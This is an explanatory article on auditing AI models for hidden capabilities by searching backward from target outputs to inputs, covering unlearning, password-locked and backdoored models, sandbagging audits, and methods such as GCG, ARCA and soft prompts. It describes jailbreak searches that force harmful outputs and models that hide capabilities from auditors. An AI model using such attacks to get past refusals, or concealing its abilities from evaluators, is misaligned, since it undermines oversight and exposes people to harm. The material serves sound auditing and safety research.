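# Searching backward from outputs to inputs to audit AI models for hidden capabilities

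## Hidden capabilities and the idea of searching backward

Before releasing an AI model, developers and outside auditors test it to learn what it can do. They usually write inputs, such as exam questions or requests for a picture, and grade the model's outputs. In inversion, the auditor instead chooses a target output, a text or image that the model supposedly cannot produce, and a computer searches for an input that produces it. Auditors have tried this on large language models and image generators. Developers now alter finished models of both kinds to remove particular knowledge, and someone then has to check whether the knowledge is gone.

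A hidden capability is something a model can do under some input, or after some small change to the model, but does not do under ordinary testing. Forward tests are badly suited to ruling one out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and warns that a score depends heavily on which examples the tester picks and how the tester words the request. This makes the absence of a capability especially hard to establish. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and a large test tries a few thousand. Wording that looks irrelevant can matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding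 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### Four ways to hide a capability

Developers train most chat models to refuse hazardous requests. They pair such requests with polite refusals and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until a refusal is the more likely reply. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, in this way on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. For each question, they marked one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred reply and the correct answer as the rejected one. They measured the effect with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a stand-in for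 hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Łucki and colleagues scored whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, so a written refusal could not by itself lower the score. Accuracy on the biology questions nevertheless fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After they trained the model on ten more examples, from material that did not overlap with the hazardous topics, accuracy rose back to 57.0%, though ten such examples could hardly have taught it the subject.

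Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. In the standard early example, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used about one hour of graphics processor time to retrain Meta's Llama2-7b to continue passages from the novels with generic text. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the altered model completed it with "a talking cat and a dragon". After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next token fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 training steps. However, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the altered model readily gives Harry Potter facts when asked in Russian.

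Harry Potter is an awkward subject for unlearning experiments because so much has been written about him online that nobody can tell where a model learned what it knows. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. An experimenter trains a model on the invented biographies and then tries to remove some of them, knowing that the model could have learned them only from that training. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) shows that WMDP is also still in use.

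For image generators, the same aim is called concept erasure, and the concept to remove is an object, a style or a person. Łucki and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that the most prominent techniques only separate a concept from the prompts that used to produce it. The generator can still draw the concept, but not when a user asks for it by name.

A lock hides a capability behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. In their coding experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote programs as poor as a one-billion-parameter model's unless the prompt contained the password. They worried that a company might hide its model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

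A backdoor trigger is also a phrase in the input that switches the model's behaviour, but here an attacker plants behaviour that the developer never intended, often by slipping poisoned examples into the training data. A coding assistant might write sound programs until an odd phrase appears in the request, and then insert a security flaw. Safety researchers also build backdoored models. Hubinger and colleagues did so in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) to imitate deceptive behaviour that might arise without an attacker.

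### What it means to have a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues used an informal definition of capability because they knew of no rigorous one. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply what the model is supposed to know. If the task is translating single French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. This condition is crucial for inversion because nothing in an automatic search restricts it to reasonable prompts.

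Philosophers have approached the same difficulty by asking what "can" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up one of their accounts, on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying can mean simply that an attempt at the task is the best explanation of the output, so it need not involve a will. An evaluator can test for it by changing the input. The output should change when the evaluator alters the part that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator only rewords the rest. For example, a prompt might tell a model to answer "Paris" whatever the question, and then ask for the capital of France. The answer is right, but if it stays "Paris" when the question is about Spain, the model was following the instruction and its knowledge of geography remains untested. On this account, trained refusal mostly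 changes how often a model tries and leaves the capability in place.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on psychological measurement to describe a capability as a latent property, which can't be observed directly but explains and predicts success across tasks. By that standard, one output from one strange prompt is a very small sample for inferring a capability.

Researchers disagree about whether a model still has a capability that returns only after a little retraining. Greenblatt and colleagues define possession in a way that excludes such cases. Łucki and colleagues include them, and consider unlearning a failure if someone can recover substantial accuracy by training on data with little or no information about the removed subject. Maini and colleagues go further and require the model to behave as though it had never seen the data. The two broader standards make more sense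 for a model whose weights anyone can download, because anyone can retrain it.

### The backward problem, stated formally

This example uses a toy language model and an invented country, Norland, whose capital is Vell Harbour. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the prompt, y is the target output and M(x) is what the model produces from x under greedy decoding, the backward problem is to find an x such that M(x) = y.

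Let y be the two tokens "Vell" and "Harbour". After the prompt "Norland map", the toy model gives "Vell" a probability of 0.10 and "of" a probability of 0.50, so greedy decoding writes "of" and the attempt fails. After "Norland capital", the model gives "Vell" a probability of 0.60, and after "Norland capital Vell" it gives "Harbour" 0.90. Greedy decoding therefore writes both tokens, and the search has found an input that produces y.

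Testing only whether M(x) = y gives a search nothing to steer by, because a prompt that almost works fails just as flatly as a hopeless one. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a graded score, the log-probability of the target given the prompt:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

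The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which is easier to handle. In the toy case, "Norland capital" gives y a probability of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, whose natural logarithm is −0.62. If "Harbour" is equally likely after "Norland map Vell", the weaker prompt gives 0.09, or −2.41. The search tries to raise this logarithm towards zero. Once the probability of the whole target reaches 0.5, greedy decoding will produce it, barring ties. No factor in the product can be smaller than the product itself, so each target token has a probability of at least 0.5 at its step, and no other token can have a higher one. Jones and colleagues found that the target often appears at much lower probabilities.

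The search uses the gradient to estimate whether "capital" is worth trying in place of "map". Inside the model, each token is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. Suppose the toy model uses two numbers per token, with "map" at (0.2, 0.9), "capital" at (0.8, 0.5) and "river" at (0.3, 0.7). The gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes with each of those numbers. Suppose it is (2, −1) at the position of "map". Moving from "map" to "capital" changes the embedding by (0.6, −0.4), so the predicted gain is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.6. For "river", the predicted gain is 0.4. The estimate is rough (the true gain for "capital" is 1.79), but it lets the computer rank the whole vocabulary with little computation and then run the model on the few best candidates.

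Calculating a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal values. A search that uses only real tokens produces a hard prompt, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a widely used method of this kind. A search that can use any embedding vectors, whether or not they match a token, produces a soft prompt. With many image generators, it is also possible to search over the seed latent, the array of noise from which generation starts.

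Jones and colleagues also barred the prompt and the target from sharing any token, because otherwise the easiest solution is a prompt that contains the target and gets the model to repeat it.

### Strings, facts and skills

Fixing the output works best when the auditor is looking for a stored string, such as a poem or a private address that the model memorised word for word. The target output is then the string itself, so an exact match shows that the model produced it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, treat finding a memorised string as strong evidence that the information is still there, while a failure to find one is inconclusive.

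Facts are less closely tied to exact wording. The same answer can be worded in many ways, as Maini and colleagues stress, so an auditor who searches for only one wording may miss a model that would readily give another. A model can also output the words without having learned the fact. Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would complete with the names of sitting US senators. One prompt they found was "Russia USPS chairman", which GPT-2 completed with "Ed Markey". The model can evidently produce the senator's name, but the pairing is false, so finding it doesn't show that the model has learned anything true about Markey.

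With a skill, each input has its own correct output, so searching for a single fixed output tests only one case. The usual remedy is to fix the answers to several questions, search for one piece of text that elicits all of them, and then try that text on questions not used in the search. Łucki and colleagues fitted such prompts on six WMDP questions. Even a high score on the rest of the benchmark would be evidence of knowledge more than of skill. Li and colleagues caution that a model may know the separate pieces but lack the reasoning to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon.

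### Where a success or a failure can come from

When a search succeeds, the model may already have had the knowledge in the target output, which is what the auditor wants to find out, or the search may have added it through the prompt. At each step, the search keeps tokens that push the model towards the target, so the finished prompt can amount to a coded copy of the answer. Feng and colleagues call this information injection. They estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 carry about 1,500 bits. A four-way multiple-choice answer takes two bits, so such a prompt could in theory encode 750 answers.

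The knowledge may also have come from the auditor. An auditor who sets "Vell Harbour is the capital of Norland" as the target has written the fact down before the search begins, and a fluent model may need only slight prompting to produce that sentence. A photograph used as the target of an image search supplies much more information.

A search that succeeds even though the model lacks the knowledge is a false positive. A negative control guards against this by running the same search on a model or target where the knowledge is certainly absent. TOFU makes this easy, because a model that never trained on TOFU's invented authors cannot know about them. Retraining needs a negative control just as prompting does. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Training on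 a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the ordinary models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Failures are harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a prompt that works. Jones and colleagues measured how often this happens by running three search algorithms on GPT-2, with three-token toxic comments as targets, and looking only at targets for which at least one run had found a working prompt. On those targets, their own algorithm, ARCA, succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 29% for an older algorithm, AutoPrompt, and 4% for a third, GBDA. An auditor using only GBDA would have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 could produce almost none of these outputs. Across the full list of three-token targets, every algorithm failed more often than it succeeded, though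 some of those failures may have been inevitable because no prompt may exist for some outputs.

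## Searching for a text prompt one token at a time

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token prompts. The seed latent of an image generator can also take an enormous number of values, but they vary smoothly. A computer can change one number slightly, see whether the target becomes more likely, and continue in the same direction if it does. Tokens can't be changed slightly, because nothing in the vocabulary lies a tenth of the way from "map" to "capital". The only sure way to learn the effect of replacing a token is a forward pass, which means running the model on the new prompt. About 640,000 prompts differ from a given 20-token prompt in exactly one token, so finding the best single replacement by testing them all would take about 640,000 forward passes.

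### From HotFlip to GCG

The usual way around this problem came from research on fooling text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a program that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. They wanted to find the most damaging change to a single character without testing every one. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one position for every character in the alphabet, containing a 1 for the character present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character *a* with character *b* moves the 1 from *a*'s position to *b*'s, so the estimated effect is the derivative of the classifier's error with respect to *b*'s position minus the derivative with respect to *a*'s. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give this estimate for every possible replacement. In one story, changing "mood"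 to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, averaged the gradient over a batch of examples to search for a single string that would work on any input. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also used triggers to study what models had learned. Putting "nobody" at the start of a sentence made one model label 99.43% of valid inferences as contradictions, in line with known biases in its training data.

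Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the same kind of search to find out what knowledge BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that fill in blanks, contain. They searched for a few extra tokens that helped the model fill the blank correctly across many examples. On a test of factual recall, their prompts got the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. They treated such scores as lower bounds, since a better prompt might reveal more. They also preferred prompting to probing classifiers, which are small models trained to read information out of a larger model's internal values, because a probe can learn the answers itself. However, they fitted their extra tokens to examples with known answers, so information injection is possible here too. Even on held-out questions, a prompt could push the model towards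 generally common answers.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to make chat models answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. At each step, AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position in the prompt, whereas GCG tests them across all positions. This change made the search much more successful. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model produce each of 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 57% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%, respectively. GBDA and PEZ, two methods that search over continuous values and then convert the result to tokens, never succeeded.

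These figures are weak evidence of what the models knew beforehand, because Zou and colleagues' formal statement of the problem allows any token in the prompt, including tokens from the target.

For their other experiments, they fixed only the beginning of the answer, a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A full answer could take many forms, and they found that a model that began by agreeing usually went on to comply. An auditor using this shortcut must still check the rest of the answer, since the search controls only the opening words.

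### One step of GCG

GCG minimises the loss, which is the negative of the log-probability from the previous section:

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce the target y from the prompt x. Each step goes as follows, with Zou and colleagues' settings in brackets:

1. Calculate the loss for the current prompt and its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at every position. (With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, this gives 640,000 numbers.)
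2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss. (k = 256, so the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps.)
3. Create B new prompts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist. (B = 512.)
4. Run the model on all B prompts and calculate their exact losses.
5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and start again. (500 steps.)

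The shortlist relies on the assumption, stated in *ADAPT* (2026), that the gradient for a token predicts how the loss will change when that token is swapped in. This is only roughly true, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a swap is a large one. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives this as the reason the search must calculate the exact losses in step 4.

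The toy model from the previous section shows what can go wrong. The target is again "Vell Harbour", and the current prompt, "Norland map", has a loss of 2.41. Suppose the search can choose from ten tokens, shortlists three for each of the two positions, and tests four new prompts. All the numbers are invented.

| New prompt | Predicted fall in loss | Probability of target | Exact loss | Actual fall in loss |
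|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland port | 1.9 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Norland capital | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.79 |
| northern map | 0.3 | 0.08 | 2.53 | −0.12 |
| sea map | 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.59 |

The gradient ranks "port" above "capital", but "capital" has a much lower exact loss, so the search keeps "Norland capital". The step takes one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient, plus four forward passes to test the new prompts. Testing every possible swap would take 18 forward passes instead of five.

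The result also depends on chance. With four random draws from six shortlisted swaps, the search has a 48% chance of not testing "Norland capital". GCG moves to the best new prompt even if it is worse than the current one, so an unlucky draw can raise the loss. Two runs with the same target can therefore end with different prompts, or one can succeed and the other fail.

With Zou and colleagues' settings, a full run takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 forward passes to test new prompts, plus 500 forward and backward passes to compute the gradients. This is less than half the computation needed to test every swap for a single step.

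Without white-box access, an auditor can still change tokens at random and keep the changes that make the target more likely. This random search needs no gradients, only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs. It wastes more attempts than a gradient-guided search because nothing directs it to promising tokens. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip fooled the classifier more often than a search that tried random character changes.

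### ARCA and search as a form of auditing

A few months before GCG appeared, Jones and colleagues had presented this kind of search as a way to audit models before release. In their formulation, the auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that scores how well a prompt x and an output o match the behaviour of interest. The search then maximises

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

where λ is a weight. The first term describes what the auditor is looking for, and the second favours outputs that the model would really produce from the prompt. If the auditor has a fixed target output, φ simply checks that o is equal to it. But φ can also describe the output loosely. For example, it can reward French prompts that lead to English outputs, and the search will then look for a prompt and an output together. Jones and colleagues argued that this helps with rare behaviour, since the search can edit the output directly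 instead of waiting for a change in the prompt to alter it.

Changing output tokens creates a difficulty that their algorithm, ARCA, was designed to solve. Suppose the current output is "Vell Harbour" and the search is considering another token, *v*, in place of "Vell". The change affects how likely *v* is after the prompt and how likely "Harbour" is after *v*. The gradient captures only the second effect. At the last output token there is nothing after it to affect, so the gradient is zero and gives no guidance at all. ARCA therefore splits the log-probability in two. When the search replaces token i of the output with *v*, the log-probability of the new output is

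log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

One forward pass gives the exact value of the first part for every *v*, because a language model calculates probabilities for its whole vocabulary. ARCA estimates the second part from gradients. Earlier methods took the gradient at the current token, but ARCA averages the gradients at 32 random tokens, which Jones and colleagues expected to be more accurate for distant tokens. It then calculates exact scores for the 32 best candidates. With a fixed target output, the split doesn't affect the ranking, and Jones and colleagues credit the averaging alone for ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt.

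The ban on shared tokens also had to cover near copies. If the target contains "Harbour", the prompt cannot contain "Harbours" or "Harb" either. Related words are still allowed, so the search can find associations the model has learned. For instance, it found that GPT-2 completes "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", which was out of date.

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2-large, which has 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, an open model with six billion. For the 100 senators' names, they ran each search five times and averaged the results over prompts of different lengths:

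| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2-large | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. The lowercase restriction lowered every score even though the models were unchanged, so these percentages depend on the search rules as well as on what a model can do. The searches were quick compared with GCG. On a separate set of targets, ARCA took an average of 11.5 seconds to find a prompt for a three-token output.

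The advantage of the split was clearest when the output was not fixed. Jones and colleagues looked for harmless prompts that lead to toxic outputs, and ARCA reliably found some while AutoPrompt found none. They first used a neural network to judge toxicity, but the search found text that the network wrongly rated as toxic, so they switched to a simpler score that rates each token separately. Searching for a loosely described target can therefore produce a distinct kind of false positive, which exploits a weakness in the scoring function.

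### Why the prompts look like gibberish

The loss in GCG depends only on the probability of the target, so the search does not favor readable prompts, and meaningful sentences are a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences. Shin and colleagues' best prompt for judging film reviews with RoBERTa put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of test reviews correctly with this prompt, compared with 85.2% with a sensible one they wrote by hand.

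Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, showed that many ordinary prompts have unintelligible counterparts that lead to similar behaviour, often in other models too. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) examined such prompts in six models and found some structure in them. The last token is often intelligible and strongly affects what follows. A few of the earlier tokens can be deleted without effect, probably because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. Some of the rest are keywords loosely related to the output, and others are filler that unrelated words can replace.

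Researchers disagree about whether models process these prompts normally. *Evil twins are not that evil* reports that some of the same edits have similar effects on natural text, and suggests that the prompts work through ordinary language processing. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that models process them differently from human prompts at every level of the network, with different internal units becoming active. As a negative control, it also showed that effective gibberish prompts arose only in trained models, so the search can't extract arbitrary outputs from a network that has learned nothing. This result doesn't rule out information injection in a trained model, which has learned to follow and copy its input.

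Gibberish prompts have drawbacks for an auditor. Ordinary users are unlikely to type them, and an auditor reading one can't easily tell whether it contains a coded copy of the target.

### Looking for natural prompts

The simplest way to make the prompts more natural is a fluency penalty. Jones and colleagues added the average log-probability of each prompt token, given the tokens before it, to the score. They also made some prompts begin with fixed words, such as "She said". A stronger penalty makes the prompt more natural but leaves fewer ways to reach the target. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared methods on fluency and on success in reaching the target, and found that the leading ones struggled to achieve both. They improved the balance by adding a language model to help with the edits, or a diffusion model to fill in parts of the text.

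In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the separate search for each target with an investigator, a language model trained to write a prompt for a given target output. Training data are easy to make because running a model forward is much easier than running it backward. They took a million passages of web text, used Llama-3.1 8B to continue each one, and trained the investigator to reconstruct the passage from the continuation. The investigator's prompts were on the right subject but often failed to elicit the exact target.

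In the second stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues checked which prompts made the target more likely, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the investigator to prefer them. This stage requires the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

DPO raised the average log-probability score from −1.229 to −0.922 on a test with 4,096 targets. The test is a useful check on the search because Llama had generated each target from a known prompt. A working prompt therefore existed for every target, and any failure to find one must be due to the investigator.

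However, DPO also made the prompts less varied, and some investigators mostly wrote prompts telling the model to repeat the target. Jones and colleagues' ban on shared tokens would have prevented this. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues instead trained more investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written. The new investigators found other approaches, such as opening a passage that the target naturally continues. The combined set was more varied than DPO alone, and its best prompt for each target scored higher on average (−0.528 compared with −0.621).

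They also tried the method on harmful strings like those used by Zou and colleagues. With 25 attempts per string, a DPO-trained investigator got Llama-3.1 8B to produce 98.8% of them exactly. They list GCG's 57% alongside this result, but warn that the GCG figure comes from an older model and different test strings. The same prompts got the larger Llama-3.3 70B to produce 75.8% of the strings, but OpenAI's GPT-4o produced only about 10%. On a related test of requests that models should refuse, the investigator succeeded every time, as did a gradient-free attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used longer prompts.

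An investigator can also search for a prompt whose output fits a description. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues took common misconceptions and looked for prompts that would make Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct support them. Their best method succeeded for 85.2% of the misconceptions, compared with 81.7% for an investigator with only the first stage of training. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued the story. The judge, another copy of the same model, counted this as support for the claim, although continuing a story about vampires hardly shows that a model has false beliefs about them.

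More recent investigators don't have to write a single perfect prompt. In *AuditBench* (2026), the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that can choose between several tools for questioning the audited model or examining its internal values.

### Reliability and newer methods

The length and wording of the target text affect the odds of success, whatever the model has learned. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) searched for gibberish prompts that would make several open models produce chosen texts. The search succeeded less often on longer texts and on collections of text that were less predictable to the models. Corporate emails were the hardest. An auditor therefore learns less when a search fails on a long, unusual text than when it fails on a short, predictable one.

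GCG's success also depends on the model. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GCG on three open models to get answers to harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers harmful 62.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B (the names give the models' approximate sizes in billions of parameters). Without GCG's added text, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was about zero.

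Tan and colleagues concluded that larger models are harder to search. That may be right, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The searches were also short. Each ran for 200 steps with 100 new prompts per step, or 20,000 forward passes, less than a tenth of the number Zou and colleagues used. A longer search might have done better on the largest model.

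The measured success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Many studies count an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". By that standard, the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% instead of 62.6%. Because the standard counts evasive or useless answers as successes, an auditor who relied on it would greatly overestimate what the search had revealed.

GCG remains the usual starting point for finding hard prompts, which are made of discrete tokens. Soft prompts avoid that constraint. Łucki and colleagues' Enhanced GCG adapts the method to unlearned models, and other researchers use GCG to find the shortest prompt that produces a memorised text. Tan and colleagues' variant, T-GCG, sometimes accepts a slightly worse prompt to escape a dead end, but it did no better than GCG when GPT-4o judged the results. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*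 (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient but still scores candidates exactly.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) made a more radical change, tested on small models trained on sequences from hidden random processes, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. These models learn to infer the process from the sequence so far. The method first samples sequences from the model without a prompt, to estimate which processes the model has learned to expect. Then, without running the model again, it calculates which prompt would make the model infer a process that tends to produce the desired output. The same samples can be reused for any number of target outputs. The method clearly beat GCG in some tests, particularly with six-token prompts on one of the two types of model, but GCG did as well or better in others. The calculation requires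 knowing the form of the hidden processes, which is possible for coin tosses but much harder for ordinary language.

AI systems can now improve the search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods designed optimisers that outperformed all of them at making models output random token sequences. Because the sequences were random, no model could have known them beforehand.

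## Optimising embeddings instead of words

An auditor with white-box access can give the model embedding vectors directly instead of tokens. The search can then follow the gradient in small steps instead of swapping one token for another. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) used such vectors, called soft prompts, to query models after unlearning.

### Following the gradient

They place one, five or 20 vectors after the question and repeat a single update:

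e_new = e − α · sign(∇L)

Here e is the soft prompt, L is the loss from the previous section, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every number in the soft prompt moves by the same amount.

In the toy model, the second vector of the prompt "Norland map" is (0.2, 0.9). The gradient of the log-probability there is (2, −1), so the gradient of the loss is (−2, 1). With α = 0.1, the update moves the vector to (0.3, 0.8), and the predicted fall in loss is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. No token has the embedding (0.3, 0.8), but the model can process it like any other vector. The computer then calculates the gradient at the new point and updates the vector again.

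Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, because the search doesn't need to draw up a shortlist or compare new prompts. Against unlearned models, Schwinn and colleagues ran only 100 steps, while a full GCG run needs over 256,000 forward passes. They also timed how long both methods took to get five open chat models to answer harmful requests. Soft prompts took a little over one second per request on average and always succeeded, while GCG took more than 22 minutes and often failed.

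The drawback is that optimised vectors can't be typed as text, and replacing each one with the nearest token's embedding gives a prompt that doesn't work. Users of a website can send only text, so a successful soft prompt is poor evidence of what they could make a model do. Soft prompts matter more for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can supply vectors directly. Schwinn and colleagues did produce text prompts indirectly, by using a soft prompt to make Llama 2 write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) in ordinary language. With 200 attempts per request, these worked on 43.6% of harmful requests that the search had not used.

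### Questioning the Harry Potter model

Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers to test Eldan and Russinovich's altered Llama 2. The target output never contained the answer. For the question about Harry's two best friends, the target was an opening such as "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are", and the model had to supply the names. They counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared.

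The original Llama 2 answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the altered model answered two (3.6%). Schwinn and colleagues then tried two kinds of attack. An individual attack fits a new soft prompt to each question. A universal attack fits one soft prompt to all the questions together by minimising the average loss across them.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's values determine the next token. Schwinn and colleagues also converted the values at every layer into tokens, in case an earlier layer held an answer that later layers suppressed. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

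| Attack | Layers read | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last only | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Individual | All | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Universal | Last only | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Universal | All | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

Longer soft prompts did no better and usually did worse, and the universal attack beat the individual one throughout. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a search with more freedom produces the opening phrase more exactly but damages the text that follows. Some of the successful answers were garbled. For example, when asked to name the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model produced several emojis before "Fluffy".

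These percentages are generous because Schwinn and colleagues check the model's output repeatedly during the search and count a single correct answer as success. An appendix to the preprint gives 100 checks per question, while the conference version gives 20. Reading every layer adds many more chances, although the first 16 layers contributed no correct answers and the last contributed the most.

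Repeated sampling did nearly as well as the search. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the altered model without a soft prompt, at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At least one answer was right for 27.8% of the questions. Combining sampling with soft prompts raised this to 38.2%, above the original model's 34.5%, but the original model had only one attempt at each question. The averages for single outputs are more informative. A sampled answer was right 3.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a soft prompt that had triggered the intended opening. The soft prompts helped, but the altered model remained far less reliable than the original.

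Schwinn and colleagues also fitted a universal soft prompt to some of the questions and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to a quarter of the questions, the best version produced correct answers to 28.6% of the others (about 12 of 42). When they used half, it produced correct answers to only 17.9% (about five of 28). The test sets were small, so the difference may be due to chance.

The answers themselves are better evidence than the percentages. The attacked model answered that the village near Hogwarts is Hogsmeade and that Hagrid's giant spider is Aragog. Neither name was in the target, and a model that had never been trained on text containing them would be very unlikely to produce them, so some knowledge of the books must have survived.

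The results on TOFU, the set of invented authors, are harder to interpret. The target was always "Sure, the answer is", and the score measured how many words the output shared with the correct answer. Soft prompts raised the score from below 0.3 to about 0.5, but some of that rise could come from getting the model to write any relevant sentence. Schwinn and colleagues report no negative control on a model never trained on the authors, and they acknowledge not testing whether forcing an agreeable opening makes a model invent more.

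### Eliciting answers the model never learned

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran that negative control with a stricter target output, the whole correct answer. They asked how many soft tokens (optimised vectors) a search needed to produce it. If unlearning had worked, the search should need more soft tokens for an unlearned model than for one that still knew the answer.

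They started each search with one soft token, ran up to 3,000 steps, and doubled the number of soft tokens after each failure, up to 16. They repeated this five times per question on two open chat models, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and Llama 3 with eight billion. The average number of soft tokens hardly varied:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
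| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

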